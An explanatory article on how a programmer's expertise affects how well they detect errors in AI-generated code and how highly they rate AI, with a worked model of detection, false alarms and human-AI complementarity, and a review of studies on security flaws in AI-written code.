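# How a programmer's skill shapes the perceived usefulness of AI, and the problem of judging AI output outside one's expertise

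## What the claim says and where it comes from

People who use artificial intelligence (AI) at work often rate it highly in fields they know little about and poorly in their own. Programming illustrates this well because it has many specialities, and few programmers know more than two or three of them well. For example, a programmer with ten years' experience on the backend, the part of a website that runs on the server and stores its data, might ask an AI model for code that moves money between two accounts. She notices at once that the code subtracts from one account and adds to the other in two separate steps, so a crash in between would lose the money. She then asks for a checkout page and gets one that looks better than anything she could have made. She concludes that AI is careless with databases and excellent at web design. A web designer who looks at the same code and page finds grey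 text too pale for many people to read and a menu that nobody can open without a mouse. He also sees that the database code runs and produces the right totals, so he concludes the opposite.

Either verdict could be right on its own, since the model may well be better at one job than the other, but they cannot both be right about the same code and the same page. The natural explanation is that each person saw the errors in the work they knew how to judge and missed the errors in the rest. In everyday cases, which are less clear-cut, the disagreement could also arise because less skilled users gain more from AI or because experts ask it harder questions.

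The idea comes from a speech about newspapers by Crichton (2002), the novelist who wrote *Jurassic Park*. He described a reader who opens the paper at an article on a subject he knows well and finds that the journalist has cause and effect backwards. The reader is exasperated or amused, then turns to the foreign news and believes it. Crichton called this the Murray Gell-Mann amnesia effect, after a physicist he had once discussed it with, and joked that using a famous name made both himself and the effect seem more important. He was puzzled that readers keep trusting the newspaper, since someone who repeatedly catches an acquaintance lying soon discounts everything that person says. The only support he gave for the effect was an appeal to his listeners' own experience, though the term sounds like a finding from psychology. He had opened the speech by promising bald assertions without facts.

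Programmers have since applied the term to AI. In *Let's talk about LLMs*, James Bennett (2026) wished for a blend of "Gell-Mann amnesia" and "LLM" (large language model) to describe people who expect these models to take over every job except their own. *GeLLMan amnesia*, a post by another programmer, uses such a blend as its title and gives the examples of a chief executive who thinks engineers are no longer needed and engineers who think the same of a chief executive. In *Average Intelligence*, published in a newsletter for PHP programmers, Brent applies the original term to AI output that is only average.

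These are opinions, and most of them concern jobs more than the quality of AI output. People may exempt their own jobs from replacement out of hope, or because they know how much of their work never shows in the finished product. Bennett gives one example that is more relevant to output quality. He has spent much of his career on database-backed web applications, and he grants that a model that generates the skeleton of such an application from a description of its data must look impressive to anyone new to that work. But Rails, a toolkit for building web applications, could do the same twenty years ago. The newcomer has not missed any error, but he still overrates the result because he does not know how easy the task already was.

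In what Bennett calls the nightmare result, a non-programmer gets a program that seems to work and learns of its faults much later, perhaps after it has exposed private data or given a business a subtly wrong financial model. Such a fault is an *undetected error*, a wrong AI output that the user accepts.

### The argument

Set out step by step, the claim is this:

1. AI output contains errors in every field.
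2. The less users know of a field, the fewer of the AI's errors in it they notice.
3. Users' ratings follow the errors they notice, not the errors the AI makes.

Therefore users rate AI highest, and overrate it most, in the fields they know least.

Premise 2 concerns the *detection rate*, the share of the AI's wrong outputs that a user recognises as wrong. The argument for it is that recognising a mistake often takes the same knowledge as avoiding it, so a user without that knowledge has to judge the output by how it looks. *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026) argues that the public expects fluent language from experts, and often mistakes fluency in scientific writing for technical expertise because it has few other reliable signs. In code, the equivalent signs are tidy layout, sensible names and confident comments. Skycak, in *An LLM is like a Well-Read, Skilled Junior*,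 attributes the difficulty to missing context. A gifted junior colleague working unsupervised may believe that a project turned out well when the result is unusable, because the junior never understood the problem it was meant to solve. He thinks novices often do not realise how much of that context a model lacks, or how little of it is public. Premise 2 cannot hold equally for all errors, however, since anyone can see that a page is blank or that a program has crashed.

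Premise 3 concerns the amnesia. The backend programmer cannot judge the checkout page, but she could reason that a model that made mistakes in the field she knows probably made mistakes here too, and lower her rating of the page accordingly. If users generally adjusted by the right amount, missed errors would not inflate their ratings. Crichton's newspaper reader makes no such adjustment: he finds the errors in the article on his own subject but does not become more skeptical of the other articles. The argument therefore needs separate evidence that people miss errors and that they fail to allow for the errors they miss.

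Different journalists write a newspaper's science and foreign pages, so a bad article on physics is weak evidence about the foreign reporting. The same AI model may write both the database code and the checkout page, so it is more reasonable to let a poor opinion of one affect your opinion of the other. But models are uneven. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, use the phrase "jagged frontier" for the way a model can manage very hard tasks and fail at some that look trivial. A user who assumed that a model is equally good at everything would trust it too much on some tasks and too little on others.

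That unevenness exposes a gap in the argument. Suppose AI made many errors in database code and almost none in web design. The backend programmer would then be right to rate the design higher, and she would hardly be overrating it, since there would be almost no errors for her to miss. The argument therefore also has to assume that errors are roughly as common in the fields a user doesn't know as in the fields they do. This is plausible across a large and mixed group of users, because a field unfamiliar to one person is another's speciality, but it may be false for any single user.

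### Kinds of skill and kinds of tool

*Skill* here means competence at the task at hand. In programming, it draws on at least four kinds of knowledge, and a person can have plenty of one and none of another, so "knowing a field" is too coarse a description.

Programmers learn from general experience to ask what happens when the network fails halfway through, or when two customers buy the last ticket in the same second. Knowledge of a particular language is narrower. In Python, a function whose default argument is an empty list reuses that same list on every call, so data from one call can carry over into the next. Programmers experienced in other languages often make this mistake. Knowledge of a codebase, the existing body of code in a project, comes only from working on it. Even a senior newcomer will not know that the project already has a function for the job, or that only the billing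 module may write to a certain table. Knowledge of the subject matter is separate from programming skill. A payroll program can have faultless code but apply last year's tax threshold, and an accountant who has never programmed is more likely to catch that than the person who wrote it.

The backend programmer in the opening example is therefore both an expert and a novice. She has general experience, but the checkout page requires knowledge of CSS, the language that sets the look of web pages, and of how people with poor eyesight use those pages. Research that sorts people by their years of programming measures only general knowledge.

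The tools differ too, mainly in how much code they present at once. Code completion suggests the next few words or lines as a programmer types, and the programmer accepts them with a keystroke or keeps typing. A chat assistant answers a request in ordinary language with a block of code and usually an explanation, and the user copies the code into the project. A *coding agent* writes, runs and revises code over many steps with little human input, then returns a finished change that may affect dozens of files. Because an agent can run the program and fix crashes, the remaining errors are more likely to be ones that do not cause a crash. Some users do not read the result closely, a practice known as *vibe coding*. A person can vibe code with no programming skill, which is why agents matter so much to the argument.

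### How often AI is wrong at the end of 2026

Whether Premise 1 is true depends on the kind of task and on what counts as an error. It is easy to overstate if one remembers older models, and easy to dismiss now that AI has reached the gold-medal standard at the world finals of the main university programming contest.

The best models are nearly always right on easy questions, but they aren't fully reliable. Kelly and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, wrote 544 questions that people can answer without special knowledge, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They grouped the questions in families of four close variants and tested 18 models. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right over repeated tries and across the variants. Yet within every family, all five could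 produce a right answer at least once in several attempts, which suggests that they failed because they were inconsistent rather than unable to answer.

This result does not carry over directly to code, because the test includes only questions that at least one of five earlier models got wrong at least once in four tries, and because 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. The gap between one try and many still matters for ratings. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, a user who asks it twenty questions has a 46% chance of getting at least one wrong answer. Someone who tries it only once or twice and likes the answers has learned little about the model.

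The results are different for hard factual questions. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model guesses when it does not know the answer, which it calls the hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

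A rate of 59% means that the model gave a wrong answer to 59% of the questions it failed to answer correctly, not that 59% of all its answers were wrong. On the remaining 41% of those questions, it declined to answer. Out of every 100 questions, Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58 correctly, answered about 5 wrongly and declined to answer about 37. A model with the same accuracy but a rate of 59% would give about 25 wrong answers and decline to answer 17 questions. (Astra gives somewhat fewer wrong answers than that because it answers more questions correctly than Carbon.) This difference matters to the argument because a user can overlook an error only when the model presents a wrong answer as right, and the leading models of late 2026 differ widely in how often they do so.

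The questions are harder than most of what people ask. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, there are 3,000 of them, and models answer without tools, so they cannot look anything up. When it revised the test in October, Artificial Analysis (2026) also removed questions that had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between models. The rates change quickly too, so a user's sense of how far to trust AI in general can be out of date within a few months. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a fall from 92% to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, but two months later the rate for that model's successor was higher again.

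Guessing also does less harm in some tasks than in others. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, it remarked that a model should never make up facts, but that an attempt to code a new feature can be useful even if it might not work. That is true as long as somebody can tell when the attempt has failed.

The most telling measure of code itself tests more than whether the code runs. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) assumes that models can write correct code and examines whether they can write good code. The test comes from Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin. More than twenty maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter an open-source project, set tasks from their own projects and specified what would make them accept or reject a solution. On the harder second version, described in Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), Claude Opus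 5.5 had the best score, 45.5%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%. The score is a weighted total of many criteria, and a solution that fails any essential criterion gets zero, so 45.5% is not the share of changes that a maintainer would accept. These results are from October, before the release of GPT-6.2 Astra, but that model did no better than GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents.

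Cognition reports that models struggle to infer what the user wants, respect unwritten constraints, and foresee the long-term consequences of a change. A program with these faults may still run well when it is delivered, so a user who has never worked on the project would have no reason to reject it, even though the maintainer would.

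## Three explanations for higher ratings, with a worked model

A newcomer who accepts a change that the maintainer would reject will probably also think better of the AI than the maintainer does. This is the *hidden errors* explanation, the only one of the three that implies anyone has made a mistake. The *real gains* explanation is that AI adds more where the user can do less, so people who know little about a field are right to find it more useful there. The *harder questions* explanation is that people set AI harder tasks in their own field than elsewhere, so they are right that it fails more often there.

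Direct evidence supports the explanation that the gains are real. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the research, reports that AI helps less experienced programmers most. The same happens in tasks that need no training. In *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI* (Caplin, Deming and colleagues, 2024), 732 people judged from photographs whether strangers were over 21. Those who did worst alone improved most with an AI's help.

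The harder questions explanation works only if AI does worse on harder tasks and experts give it harder tasks. The AI company Anthropic reported in January 2026 that its model Claude succeeds less often on tasks that would take a human longer. There is less evidence that experts choose harder tasks. In a report that March, Anthropic (2026) found that people who had used Claude for at least six months brought it more demanding work than newer users did. But their longer use shows experience with Claude, not with a field, and they succeeded slightly more often than newer users, even on the same kind of task.

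Everyday cases usually mix the three explanations. In January 2024 Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the database Redis and blogs as antirez, wrote that AI worked well for Python but almost never gave acceptable solutions in systems programming, his speciality. He had asked GPT-4 for C code for a Bloom filter, a compact structure for testing whether an item belongs to a set. The filter needed several independent hash functions, but GPT-4 gave him two that were nearly the same. He had also asked for a Python script to summarise his rental bookings, and it worked first time. The script was an easier request, and it spared him a job he found deadly boring. He may also have looked less closely at code he would soon throw away.

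### The model

A model with invented numbers helps distinguish the explanations. Suppose an AI completes each task correctly with probability *a*. The user checks every output and recognises a wrong one with probability *d*, the *detection rate*. When she rejects an output, she does the task alone and succeeds with probability *s*, her *solo ability*. For now, assume she never rejects a correct output.

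She notices an error in (1 − a)d of the tasks, so her *perceived accuracy*, the share of outputs she believes to be correct, is

1 − (1 − a)d

A task ends well if the AI was right, or if the AI was wrong and she noticed and then succeeded alone. The joint success rate is therefore

a + (1 − a)ds

If an AI is right 80% of the time, 20 outputs in 100 are wrong. An expert with a detection rate of 80% and a solo ability of 90% catches 16 of them and redoes 14.4 correctly on average. She believes that 84 outputs were correct, finishes with 94.4 correct tasks and accepts 4 errors. A novice with a detection rate of 20% and a solo ability of 30% catches 4 and redoes 1.2 correctly on average. He believes that 96 outputs were correct, finishes with 81.2 correct tasks and accepts 16 errors.

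The novice's higher opinion of AI is partly justified. AI adds 51.2 tasks to the 30 he would have completed alone, but only 4.4 to the 90 the expert would have completed. If "useful" means an improvement on working alone, he is right to rate AI as more useful than she does. But he overestimates its accuracy by 16 points, while she overestimates it by only 4. If there are no false alarms, the overestimate always equals the percentage of outputs with undetected errors, because the user wrongly counts those outputs as correct.

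The expert's gain depends much more on checking than the novice's does. The AI is right on 56 tasks that the novice would have failed, but he loses 4.8 that he would have got right alone because he accepts wrong output. If he accepted everything, he would still gain 50. The expert gains 8 tasks and loses 3.6 in the same way. If she accepted everything, she would finish with 80, ten fewer than without AI. She has to catch about 56% of the AI's errors to break even.

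Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found something like the novice's pattern in real people. They showed participants an AI's two most likely answers to questions on which it had low confidence, and accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. Accuracy improved by 17.4 points where the AI's suggestion was correct and by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, where it was wrong.

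The table repeats the calculation for an AI that is right 98% of the time.

| | Expert, AI 80% accurate | Novice, AI 80% accurate | Expert, AI 98% accurate | Novice, AI 98% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived accuracy | 84% | 96% | 98.4% | 99.6% |
| Joint success | 94.4% | 81.2% | 99.4% | 98.1% |
| Gain over working alone (points) | 4.4 | 51.2 | 9.4 | 68.1 |
| Undetected errors per 100 tasks | 4 | 16 | 0.4 | 1.6 |

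The difference in accuracy ratings shrinks from 12 points to 1.2, while the difference in gains grows from 46.8 points to 58.7. So if novices still find AI much more useful than experts do once it is nearly always right, hidden errors can explain little of that difference.

The expert's rating also rises faster as AI improves. Each extra point of real accuracy adds *d* points to perceived accuracy, 0.8 for the expert and 0.2 for the novice, so a novice should be slow to notice that a model has improved or worsened. Sanfilippo's change of mind fits this. By January 2026 he was calling systems programming "particularly apt" for AI.

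### When checking does harm

Real users also reject correct work. Let *f* be the false-alarm rate, the share of correct outputs that the user rejects. The user then redoes af of all tasks needlessly and fails at a share 1 − s of them, so joint success falls by af(1 − s). Checking beats accepting everything only if

s(1 − a)d > af(1 − s)

The left side is the share of tasks that checking repairs, and the right side is the share that it spoils.

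Suppose that the AI is right 98% of the time and that both users reject 5% of its correct outputs. In 1,000 tasks, the expert repairs 14.4 wrong outputs and spoils 4.9 correct ones, so her checking helps. The novice repairs 1.2 and spoils 34.3, so his checking lowers the share of correct tasks from 98% to 94.7%. He still does far better than he would without AI.

False alarms can also make users underrate the AI instead of overrating it. The expert now believes that 93.5% of the outputs were correct and the novice believes that 94.7% were, both below the true 98%. Three-quarters of the outputs the expert rejects are correct. Checking is still worthwhile for her because she nearly always succeeds when she redoes the work.

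It might seem that the novice should simply be more suspicious. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes measuring checkers with signal detection theory, which shows why this fails. Each output looks more or less suspicious to the user, wrong ones tend to look more so, and the user rejects everything above some threshold. A lower threshold catches more errors but also rejects more correct work. The user's power to tell the two apart is

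z(d) + z(1 − f)

where z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. This comes to about 2.5 for the expert and 0.8 for the novice. If the novice lowered his threshold until he caught half the errors, he would also reject 21% of the correct outputs, and his joint success with the 98%-accurate AI would drop to about 84%.

*EduPanel* (2026) describes a test in which experts reviewed an AI's assessments of teaching videos, some with planted errors. They caught 44% of the errors and rejected 10% of the correct assessments. At those rates, checking an 80%-accurate AI helps anyone whose solo ability is above 48%, but checking a 98%-accurate one helps only people above 92%.

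In experiments, people have also made AI answers worse by overriding them. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), which used models that are now old, people without specialist knowledge were right 33% of the time when they changed the AI's answer, while the AI had been right on 39% of the same questions. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants would similarly have done better to accept every verdict from an AI that was about 89% accurate at detecting lies.

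### Complementarity

A person and an AI achieve *complementarity* when their joint success rate is higher than both *a* and *s*. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) uses "human augmentation" for the weaker condition that the pair beats the person working alone. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) treats complementarity as a yes-or-no property relative to a particular task and set of data. The backend programmer and an AI could therefore achieve it on database code but not on checkout pages.

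With the 80%-accurate AI and no false alarms, both users do better than they or the AI would alone, although the novice beats the AI by only 1.2 points. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the expert reaches 94%, still above her own 90%, but the novice reaches only 78.4%, below the AI's 80%. With the 98%-accurate AI and the same false-alarm rate, again only the expert does better than both she and the AI would alone.

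*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves a more general version of this result. It assumes that when the person and the AI agree, their shared answer stands. If the AI is more accurate, complementarity then occurs exactly when the person is right more often than wrong in overriding it, which in this model is the inequality above. If the person is more accurate, they need to be right more often than wrong when they switch to the AI's answer.

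Campagner and colleagues also examined seven sets of clinical data and found complementarity in three. In one of the failures, radiologists reading knee scans kept their own answer over a simulated AI's 440 times, and were right 202 times and wrong 238 times. Their final accuracy was 77%, below the 80% the AI scored alone. Specialists diagnosing colorectal lesions from video were right in 954 such cases and wrong in 251. Their accuracy was 80% with the AI, compared with 77% without it and 73% for the AI alone. Professional expertise was therefore not enough unless the specialists could tell which of the AI's answers to override.

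Complementarity is the exception in the wider literature. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 420 papers and found that people with AI outperformed people alone by about half a standard deviation. In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination did about a third of a standard deviation worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone. The novice with false alarms is in much the same position, because AI helps him a great deal but he would do better still by leaving the task to it.

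### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that both users bring equal tasks and get equally accurate output. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) gives reason to doubt this. In about 400,000 sessions with Anthropic's coding agent, novices succeeded, with hard evidence such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users of intermediate skill and above on comparable tasks. Better instructions may have produced better output. But the success rate also reflects the user's own contribution, and Claude rated users' expertise partly by whether they corrected it, so catching errors helped a user count as an expert.

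Suppose the novice's instructions are so vague that he gets correct output only 60% of the time. If he never rejects correct output, he perceives 92% accuracy, still above the expert's 84%, and accepts 32 wrong outputs in every 100. His gain shrinks to 32.4 points. If only 30% of his output were correct, his gain would be 4.2 points, slightly less than the expert's. Unequal output might therefore help explain why AI sometimes widens gaps between people. *Verified, not generated* (2026) observes that in the studies where AI widened gaps or did harm, users had to decide for themselves what to accept.

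The model also assumes that the person's and the AI's errors are independent, which is doubtful because tasks the AI gets wrong are often hard for people too. Xu and colleagues found that people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions. Given how often each was right overall, the figure would have been roughly 15% if their errors were independent. If the expert could do only 60% of the tasks that the AI gets wrong, and 97.5% of the others, her solo ability would still be 90%. But her joint success with the 80%-accurate AI would be 89.6%, so she would do slightly better without it.

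Holding the detection rate fixed as AI improves is also optimistic. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that human inspectors miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare. If the expert's detection rate fell to 50% with the 98%-accurate AI, she would accept 1 error per 100 outputs instead of 0.4, and her perceived accuracy would rise to 99%.

Finally, the model leaves out time. The expert has to check about six outputs for every error she catches when the AI is 80% accurate, and more than sixty when it is 98% accurate. In July 2026 antirez still checked all the AI-written code he contributed to Redis, but considered this mostly pointless and expected AI reviewers to find far more errors than he would. The model also leaves out AI's speed, which could make AI very useful to an expert even if it didn't raise her success rate.

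### Telling the explanations apart

We cannot tell from ratings alone which explanation is correct. Suppose a programmer rates AI as 84% accurate in her own field and 96% accurate elsewhere. The AI may be right 80% of the time in both, while the share of its errors she catches falls from 80% in her field to 20% outside it. Or she may catch 80% of its errors in both, while the AI is right on 80% of the hard questions she asks in her own field and 95% of the easy ones she asks elsewhere. Both cases produce the same ratings, but outside her field she accepts 16 wrong answers for every 100 questions in the first case and 1 in the second.

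Researchers can rule out differences in question difficulty by establishing which outputs are correct, then giving the same outputs to people of different skill. If they ask only whether each output is correct, differences in what people could have done alone should not directly affect the answers. The remaining differences are in how often people catch errors or flag correct outputs as wrong. If natural errors are too rare, researchers can plant some.

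Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, made a comparison of this kind using fiction. In a blind test, they asked 28 trained writers and 131 lay readers to choose between passages by people and by AI. The writers preferred the human passage in 82.7% of cases when the AI had worked from a prompt, but preferred the AI's passage in 62% of cases when it had been further trained on an author's complete works. Lay readers preferred the AI in both conditions. They may be less sensitive judges, or they may have different tastes, and fiction lacks the answer key that code often has to settle the matter.

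Researchers could also compare each person's ratings across several fields, again with correctness known, which holds temperament and general standards fixed. If hidden errors are responsible, perceived accuracy should exceed real accuracy by more in the unfamiliar fields. If harder questions are responsible, ratings should fall only where the AI does worse. To detect real gains, researchers would have to ask how much the AI helped separately from how often it was right, and have each person do some of the tasks without it.

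## How a programmer's skill affects the errors they find

According to Premise 2, the less users know about a field, the fewer of the AI's errors they notice in it. How true this is depends on the error. Anyone can see that a program has crashed, but even professional programmers regularly overlook security flaws in code they have just finished.

### What it takes to see an error

Errors differ in what a person has to do, or has to know, to discover them.

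| What reveals the error | Example | Who is likely to notice |
|---|---|---|
| A crash | The program stops when a customer clicks "Pay" | Anyone who runs it |
| Visibly wrong output | An invoice shows a negative total | Anyone who looks at the result and knows roughly what to expect |
| Reading the code | The lines that handle refunds never run | Someone who knows the language |
| Knowledge of security, statistics or the subject matter | The program lets any user edit any other user's profile | Someone who has that knowledge and thinks to apply it |

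Which errors a user notices also depends on how thoroughly they try out the program. If a program crashes only on 29 February, the user won't see the crash unless they run it on that date.

Suppose that a company with several shops wants to know what share of its visitors buy something, and an AI writes this Python function:

```python
def conversion_rate(shops):
    """Return the share of all visitors who bought something."""
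    rates = [shop["buyers"] / shop["visitors"] for shop in shops]
    return sum(rates) / len(rates)
```

The function works out a rate for each shop and then averages the rates, which gives a small shop as much weight as a large one. If one shop had 10 buyers among 20 visitors and another had 100 among 2,000, it returns 27.5%, but only 110 of the 2,020 visitors bought something, which is 5.4%. The mistake makes no difference when the shops have the same number of visitors, so a user who tries the function on two shops with 1,000 visitors each will get the right answer.

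A data analyst would probably recognise an average of averages at a glance. The manager of the shops may be unable to read the code, but she would reject 27.5% because she knows that far fewer than a quarter of her visitors buy anything. She would have no reason to reject 6%. A programmer with years of experience but no particular interest in statistics might read every line and object instead that the function crashes if a shop had no visitors, which is a real fault that the analyst might well miss.

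In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2024), Kabir and colleagues gave ChatGPT 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, and found incorrect information in 52% of its answers. The 12 programmers in their user study overlooked such information 39% of the time. They tended to notice obvious errors and miss those they could have found only by running code or consulting the documentation. ChatGPT was a much weaker system then, so the 52% is out of date. Programmers may now overlook more than 39% of errors if better models make fewer obvious mistakes.

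A user's detection rate is therefore an average over different kinds of error, and it can fall when the AI improves. In the worked example, the AI gave 20 wrong outputs in 100, of which the expert caught 16 and the novice caught 4. Suppose the 4 that the novice caught were all crashes, and that the expert caught them too. A coding agent that runs its own code and fixes the crashes would get 84 outputs right instead of 80. The expert would now catch 12 of the remaining 16 errors, a detection rate of 75%, down from 80%. The novice would catch none, so he would believe every output was correct, though he would still be accepting 16 errors, as many as before.

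Coding agents in 2026 leave many errors that running the program will not reveal. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) took 150 real security flaws in existing software, removed the code around each one, and had six agents rewrite it at three scales, from a single function to a large part of the project. The instructions described what the software should do but did not mention security. Depending on the agent, the new code passed hidden tests of whether it worked in 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks. But even the best agent, Claude Fable 5, produced code that both worked and resisted attack in only 25.1% of tasks, so about two-thirds or more of each agent's working solutions were insecure.

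Wu and colleagues give the example of a program for importing documents. It can unpack ordinary archives correctly and still let a specially prepared archive write files outside the intended folder. Someone who imports only their own documents will never see anything wrong. The researchers picked places where human programmers had already made a mistake, and they favoured difficult ones, so their figures exaggerate how often everyday AI code is insecure. But other tests have also found that working AI code is often insecure. In *BaxBench*, one of the tests reviewed in *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), real attacks succeeded against around half of the AI-written web applications that worked correctly.

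### People who cannot program

Someone who cannot read code has to judge it by what it produces or by what the AI says about it. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025) examined how well people do this when they know the subject matter. Its ten participants worked in marketing, sales or business development. All had degrees and used marketing data at least once a month, but none had worked in programming or data science.

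Each participant read an AI's answers to eight questions about 27 weeks of sales at an imaginary television company. The AI, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1, had written and run code for each question and then explained its methods and results in ordinary language. Participants saw the explanations but not the code. Every answer contained at least one flaw in the AI's approach. Virk and Liu corrected the explanations where necessary to match the code, so a reader could in principle find the flaws from the text alone.

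They also encouraged participants to look for errors. A highlighted note on every task warned that the AI often made mistakes and that some were hard to notice. Participants had to restate the AI's methods in their own words before judging them, and the three who did best earned a $6 bonus on top of their $8 fee.

Even so, the group did not find any flaw consistently. Many flaws were noticed by only one participant, and all ten missed some that could have led to a bad business decision. In one task, the AI had to find the combination of prices, advertising and other factors that would maximise sales, but it considered only values the company had already tried. Nobody objected, although spending more on advertising than ever before is an obvious idea and requires no technical knowledge.

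Their knowledge of marketing helped less than one might expect. Most didn't notice that the AI left out holidays when it explained sudden peaks in sales, and none named the other variables it should have used to predict sales. They were better at spotting mistakes in the explanation than omissions, perhaps because a reader has to think of a better answer to notice what is missing.

They could sometimes criticise technical work, and about 72% of the flaws they identified involved technical content. But they also raised false alarms. One manager thought the AI should have used more of the data to test its model than to train it, which is the reverse of normal practice.

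Virk and Liu then gave new answers to 18 more people of the same kind. They divided each answer into clearly marked steps, and in half the cases they added two alternatives to each step. The steps made a large difference to how many people noticed only one of the flaws. The AI had to say how much sales would rise at the best price between $800 and $1,200, but it had tested only $1,000. Five of the ten people in the first survey noticed this flaw. In the second survey, eight of the nine who saw only the steps noticed it, compared with four of the nine who also saw alternatives. With groups this small, even the difference between eight and four could easily be chance.

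Virk and Liu's results show that people without programming skill miss serious errors even when they are looking for them. Virk and Liu did not give the same answers to data scientists, so the results don't show whether experts would have found more, though experts presumably would have noticed more of the statistical mistakes. Lack of knowledge is a weaker explanation for overlooking the missing holidays, since anyone in marketing knows that holidays affect sales. The participants seem to have had trouble applying what they knew to a method they did not understand. Similarly, an accountant may notice last year's tax threshold on a payslip but miss it in a description of how the payroll program works.

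### Beginners and professionals

For *The Widening Gap* (2024), Prather and colleagues observed 21 students solving a programming problem with AI. All were beginners, so their range of skill was narrow. Students who were coping well ignored the AI's wrong or unhelpful suggestions and used the others to write code they had already planned. Struggling students were more likely to follow misleading suggestions, and they often finished with too high an opinion of their own work. Premise 2 predicts this pattern, although it is hard to separate programming knowledge from general study habits in so small a group.

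Prather also took part in a much larger study of beginners, *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026), which covered 917 students on an introductory C course. The students described what a program should do, and an AI wrote it. Whenever the AI's code would have passed the tests, the researchers' system tried to replace it with a version containing a small bug. The students then saw which test had failed. They were more likely to edit the code directly after a planted bug than after a failure caused by their own prompt, and their next attempt was more likely to succeed.

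Pădurean and colleagues could not measure how many bugs the students would have found unaided, because a failed test had already revealed each one. But their results show why it matters to distinguish finding an error from fixing it. A beginner may be able to repair a loop that starts in the wrong place once something draws attention to it. A good set of tests can therefore help a beginner find more errors without making the beginner more skilled.

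Professionals report checking AI-written code more often than less experienced people do. Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026), in *From Prompting to Verification*, surveyed 162 people who vibe code, split equally among non-developers, novices and professionals. About 45% of the professionals said they always checked the code before using it. The only respondents who said they never checked were non-developers. Non-developers were also the most likely to give up on debugging because they could not understand the AI's code, and they relied more than professionals did on asking the AI to try again.

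These differences between the groups disappeared when Fawzy and colleagues controlled for how long people had been vibe coding, how many hours a week they spent on it and how much they programmed without it. People who programmed more without vibe coding checked more often, whatever they called themselves. That fits the idea that practice at writing code helps people read it, but people who enjoy reading code may also write more of it. The survey also does not establish that people who checked more often found more errors.

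### Experience and security flaws

Security is the area where researchers have most often compared programmers of different backgrounds. It is a demanding test of Premise 2 because an insecure program usually works normally until somebody attacks it.

Perry and colleagues did the best-known early experiment, *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2023). They gave security-related tasks in Python, JavaScript and C to 47 students and professionals, some of whom had an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex, a model now long obsolete. Those with the assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure. As Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, participants with security experience were less likely to trust the AI's output and copy it. This suggests they recognised more of its faults,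 but they may just have been warier of all its output.

Other experiments have not consistently found that AI makes code less secure. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) summarises two of them. In one, 58 students wrote a shopping list program in C, and those with AI produced at most 10% more critical security bugs than those without. In the other, 25 students and professionals wrote more secure code with GitHub Copilot when the problem was hard, and code about as secure as without it when the problem was easy. Premise 2, however, depends on whether more experienced people end up with fewer flaws when they use AI.

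The largest of these experiments supports a qualified yes. Jost and colleagues asked 159 developers, some of them freelancers, to build part of a website where users could register, log in and manage a list of links. A third worked without AI, a third used the free version of Google's Gemini and a third used the paid version. The researchers told everyone to pay attention to security. They checked the 138 working programs for five common weaknesses and gave each one point for every weakness it avoided.

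More experienced programmers tended to score higher. An increase of one standard deviation in general programming experience, or about five years, raised the odds of passing a check by either 23% or 43%; the paper gives both figures. The correlation between experience and score was only 0.2, so experience alone accounts for about 4% of the variation in scores. Eleven of the participants who used Gemini mentioned relying on their knowledge or experience to assess its suggestions, while another admitted to not knowing enough about security to tell whether the code was insecure.

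That admission is what Premise 2 describes, but the scores are less direct evidence. Jost and colleagues marked the finished programs and did not record which flaws had come from Gemini or which ones the participants had removed. They also estimated the effect of experience across all three groups, including the one without AI. Experienced programmers may therefore have scored better because they wrote safer code themselves, even if they were no better at finding faults in Gemini's.

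The average scores were also low, at 1.8 out of 5 without AI, 2.1 with the free version of Gemini and 2.3 with the paid version. In every group, more than 90% of the programs were open to cross-site request forgery, an attack in which one website tricks a visitor's browser into sending commands to another. Only 7% to 21% allowed an attacker to insert database commands through a form. Even when asked for secure code, then, almost all programmers leave in certain flaws, and their experience can make little difference to those.

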